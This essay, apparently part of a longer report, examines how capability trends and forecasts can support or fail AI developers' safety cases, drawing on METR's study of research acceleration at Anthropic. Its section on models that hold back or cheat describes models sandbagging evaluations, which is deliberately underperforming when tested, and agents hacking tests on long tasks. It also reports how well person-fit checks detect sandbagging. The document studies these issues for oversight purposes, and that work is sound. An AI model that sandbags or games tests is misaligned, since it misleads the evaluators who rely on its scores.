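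METR then studied the pace of research at Anthropic directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for 11 weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

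The public part of the evidence is an AECI slope ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 could be too high. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case 1.9 could be a better guide to real capability than 1.4.

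In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. This gives some support to Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview in April. A conclusion about what was driving progress may therefore have been right in April but out of date by October.

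AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it covers well-specified tasks. Much real research consists of deciding which problem to work on, and no AECI score measures that directly.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold depends on the wording. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its study, explains that the policy in effect since July 2026 sets two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must be plausibly due to AI. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's study, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

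The slope ratio does not settle whether the pace has doubled. If the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is treated as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the ratio is above 2 is about 40%. If the policy instead required AI alone to double the pace, METR's central figures would fall short, because AI's 80% share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives a ratio of 1.7. However, if AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, a comparison with that year understates its total effect.

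On the day it published the study, METR also released its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold by then. Risk can still be low after the threshold is crossed, because the threshold is meant to give warning. But a safety case that rested only on "not yet by a factor of 2" would have relied on the premise METR found doubtful.

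### How much room a forecast leaves

A headroom claim can be put in numbers. Suppose that a dangerous threshold lies 15 points above the best current model, that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and that the next assessment is six months away. The expected gain is 7 points, which leaves a margin of 8. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, a model will reach the threshold only if the forecast is too low by more than two standard deviations. The general formula is

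chance of crossing = Φ((pace × time − headroom) / error)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. Here that number is −2, and the chance is about 2%.

Now suppose that the pace has doubled without anyone noticing. The expected gain is 14 points, the margin shrinks to 1 point, and the chance of crossing rises to 40%.

| Time until the next assessment | Chance at 14 points a year | Chance at 28 points a year |
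|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% | 2% |
| 6 months | 2% | 40% |
| 6 months, with unreleased models six weeks ahead | 6% | 71% |

The last row applies when the developer measures its headroom from released models but already uses stronger ones internally. A model can do harm inside a company before its release. Anthropic's staff, for example, began using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company published the system card.

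A forecaster who gives the doubled pace a 10% probability should put the overall six-month risk at about 6%, rising to 21% if that probability is 50%. Even at 10%, the possibility of a faster pace adds more to the risk than ordinary prediction error does. A doubling is also hard to rule out, because detecting one took two to three months even in Ho and colleagues' favourable simulations.

An error of 4 points is not especially pessimistic, because Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend and Claude Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above Epoch AI's. The bell curve may also understate the risk of large jumps, because a new training method can raise a model's score by much more than the usual scatter around the trend.

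### Thresholds with no place on the scale

The 15 points in this example are arbitrary, and for many real thresholds a developer would have trouble finding a better figure. Policies describe dangers in words, such as replacing senior researchers or helping to make a weapon. To place such a danger on an ability scale, the developer must estimate its difficulty, and item response theory can't do that for a task that no model has completed.

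Failures still provide a lower limit on how far a model is from a 50% success rate. Suppose the best model has failed all 20 independent attempts at a realistic version of the dangerous task. With 95% confidence, its success rate is below 14%, or −1.8 logits. If success on the task rises as steeply with ability as scores on ARC-AGI do, the model is at least 9 index points short of 50%. If success rises as gradually as scores on WeirdML, the distance is at least 23 points. The developer would need evidence about similar tasks to justify choosing one of these slopes.

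Even that headroom is measured to a 50% success rate, which may be the wrong threshold. An attacker who can try a hundred times needs a much lower success rate. If 10% is already dangerous, a model that failed all 20 attempts could already have passed the threshold, so the failures don't establish any headroom.

Uncertainty about the threshold also adds to the forecast error. If the threshold's position has a standard deviation of 5 points, the combined error rises from 4 to 6.4 points, and the six-month risk at the steady pace rises from 2% to 11%.

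Anthropic's research threshold has a different problem because it is defined by a rate of progress rather than a score. The AECI can indicate whether that rate has doubled, but a developer can confirm this only after the faster progress has lasted for some time, and the slope ratio does not identify the cause.

### General ability and particular dangers

A general index can also fail to show a jump in the one skill that matters. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its ability to attack software. The company states that its scaling policy did not require this decision, and the general capability trend was not the reason for it either.

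In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

Mythos Preview's lead on Anthropic's general index was about five months, so a general index would have shown that something unusual had happened, but not that the danger lay in exploit development (turning a known software flaw into a working attack). The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. No benchmark for this skill still had room to measure improvement. The number of serious flaws that 21 organisations reported in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply.

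The same episode shows how a comparison claim can fail. Some people argued that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equally good at hacking, and that GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe. Their evidence for equal ability came partly from benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated, such as Cybench and CyberGym. Some of the results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better, and newer tests with harder tasks revealed the gap.

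A developer could make the opposite mistake with Opus 4.7. It scored about 4.5 AECI points below Mythos Preview, which seems to support the claim that it is no more capable. If each model's general score has an error of 2 points, the chance that Opus 4.7 is actually more capable is about 6%. But if a model's skill in a particular field also typically differs from its general ability by 4 points, the chance that Opus 4.7 is better in that field is about 24%. To claim that Opus 4.7 is no better at hacking, the developer would therefore need to compare the two models on hacking tests.

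### Models that hold back or cheat

All these calculations assume that the model tried to succeed. If a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms when it detects a test, its estimated ability will be too low. This could hide an acceleration in progress, enlarge the apparent headroom and make a new model look no better than an old one.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried to detect changes in a language model's behaviour from its pattern of answers. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, covering behaviours such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully. One of their checks, person-fit, measures how improbable a language model's pattern of answers is given its estimated ability.

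For example, a model with ability 0 might take a test with one easy item (difficulty −2) and one hard item (difficulty 2). Under the Rasch formula, it has a 78% chance of passing only the easy item and a 1.4% chance of passing only the hard one. Both patterns score 50%, but an auditor who saw many of the second kind would have reason to be suspicious.

To test the method, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models they were under evaluation and instructed them to be as cautious as possible. Some models were told to do this on every item, others only in one category of harm or after a trigger phrase. The auditors set the cut-off so that it would also flag 10% of unmanipulated models.

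| Behaviour | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Cautious only in the model's weakest category | 90% |
| Cautious only after a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Cautious on every item | 35% |

Person-fit misses most models that change their behaviour everywhere, because their answers look like those of an ordinary model with a different ability. A second check, using 40 items, compares a model's new ability estimate with its earlier one. It flagged 84% of the models that were cautious on every item. Together, the two checks detected 94% to 97% of the manipulated runs of each kind.

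These results are encouraging for checking whether a known model has changed, but they give less support for relying on a trend. A new frontier model has no earlier estimate to compare with. If it underperforms evenly on every item, its answers will look like those of a weaker model, and the frontier will appear to have risen less. The experiment also used instructed models on tests of safe behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch. A safety case would need similar experiments on capability tests, with models trained to underperform.

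Models can also score too high. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes apparently successful runs on long tasks in which the agent had hacked the test or cheated in some other way. Overestimating a model's ability is usually the safer error in an inability argument. But it is dangerous in a comparison claim, because a new model that did not cheat may look no better than an older one that did, even if the new model is more capable.

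### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic's slope ratio can be reproduced in principle from public scores, but the published values come largely from internal benchmarks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found no clear explanation for why Anthropic's index, the AECI, differs from Epoch AI's public one. The best guess is that the AECI contains more programming and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's index. This could make the AECI the better measure of progress towards automated research. But because its benchmarks are largely internal, outsiders can't test whether the bend in its trend depends on a few of them.

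METR's study had more access, but a similar problem arose at publication. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would help rivals do the same. But the removal leaves the public with the AECI figures and METR's statement that it saw more evidence.

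METR's judgment deserves considerable weight because it took no payment from Anthropic for the study and could say that the redactions had affected important evidence. But METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers cannot judge those interpretations for themselves.

Missing data can also weaken an index even when no one intends to conceal anything. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Epoch AI could not use this result in its cybersecurity index because the institute had not published the model's average progress through the attack. Independent tests of public models, such as those in Kinniment and colleagues' November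 update, cannot supply the missing data for models that developers use only internally.

A developer could make its trend easier to check while keeping its research and the contents of its benchmarks secret. It could publish each model's ability estimate and error, along with each internal benchmark's difficulty and discrimination under a code name. An evaluator with the full table of results could then refit the index under several rules chosen in advance and publish every slope ratio, so readers would know whether 1.9 was typical or one of the higher results.

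### The case for using trends anyway

The best argument for using these trends is that the other evidence also has serious faults, and mostly different ones. Staff surveys depend on memory and enthusiasm, direct tests cover a limited set of tasks, and researchers' impressions are hard for anyone else to examine. A capability trend gives reviewers a number they can use to check all three.

In April, the upward bend in the slope ratio meant Anthropic had to explain publicly why it did not think AI was responsible, and say what would change its mind. Without the slope ratio, the company could have reported only that its researchers were more productive and that the model was not close to replacing them. The measure was imprecise and could not identify a cause, but it drew attention to the right issue six months before METR found that AI was probably the main cause.

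Separate lines of evidence also reduce the chance of missing a danger. Suppose direct tests would miss a dangerous model 10% of the time and a trend would fail to give warning 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, both will fail only 3% of the time. If the trend uses the same benchmarks as the direct tests, or the model deliberately underperforms on both, they could fail together as much as 10% of the time. The trend is most valuable when its data come from tests that the rest of the safety case does not use.

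This defence supports using a trend to call for more testing, but gives much less support to using one to justify less testing. A false alarm adds a few weeks of work, so even the 38% false-alarm rate in Ho and colleagues' simulations would be tolerable for a measure that only triggers an investigation. A missed acceleration, however, could leave a dangerous model in use for months.

Critics can fairly reply that a developer may explain away every alarm. Anthropic's four reasons were plausible, but it assembled them after seeing the bend, and the only evidence that directly addressed the cause was confidential. The remedy is to decide beforehand which models and benchmarks count, where the bend may fall, what ratio requires action, and who judges whether an explanation is good enough. When the threshold is 2 and the estimate is 1.97, a developer that hasn't decided these things can pick whichever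 method gives the conclusion it wants.

A headroom claim can likewise include an expiry date. In the example with 15 points of headroom, the developer could shorten the time to the next assessment from six months to about three and a half, the longest interval that keeps the risk below 5% even at twice the measured pace. It could also agree to reassess immediately if any model, released or not, scored more than 8 points above today's best.
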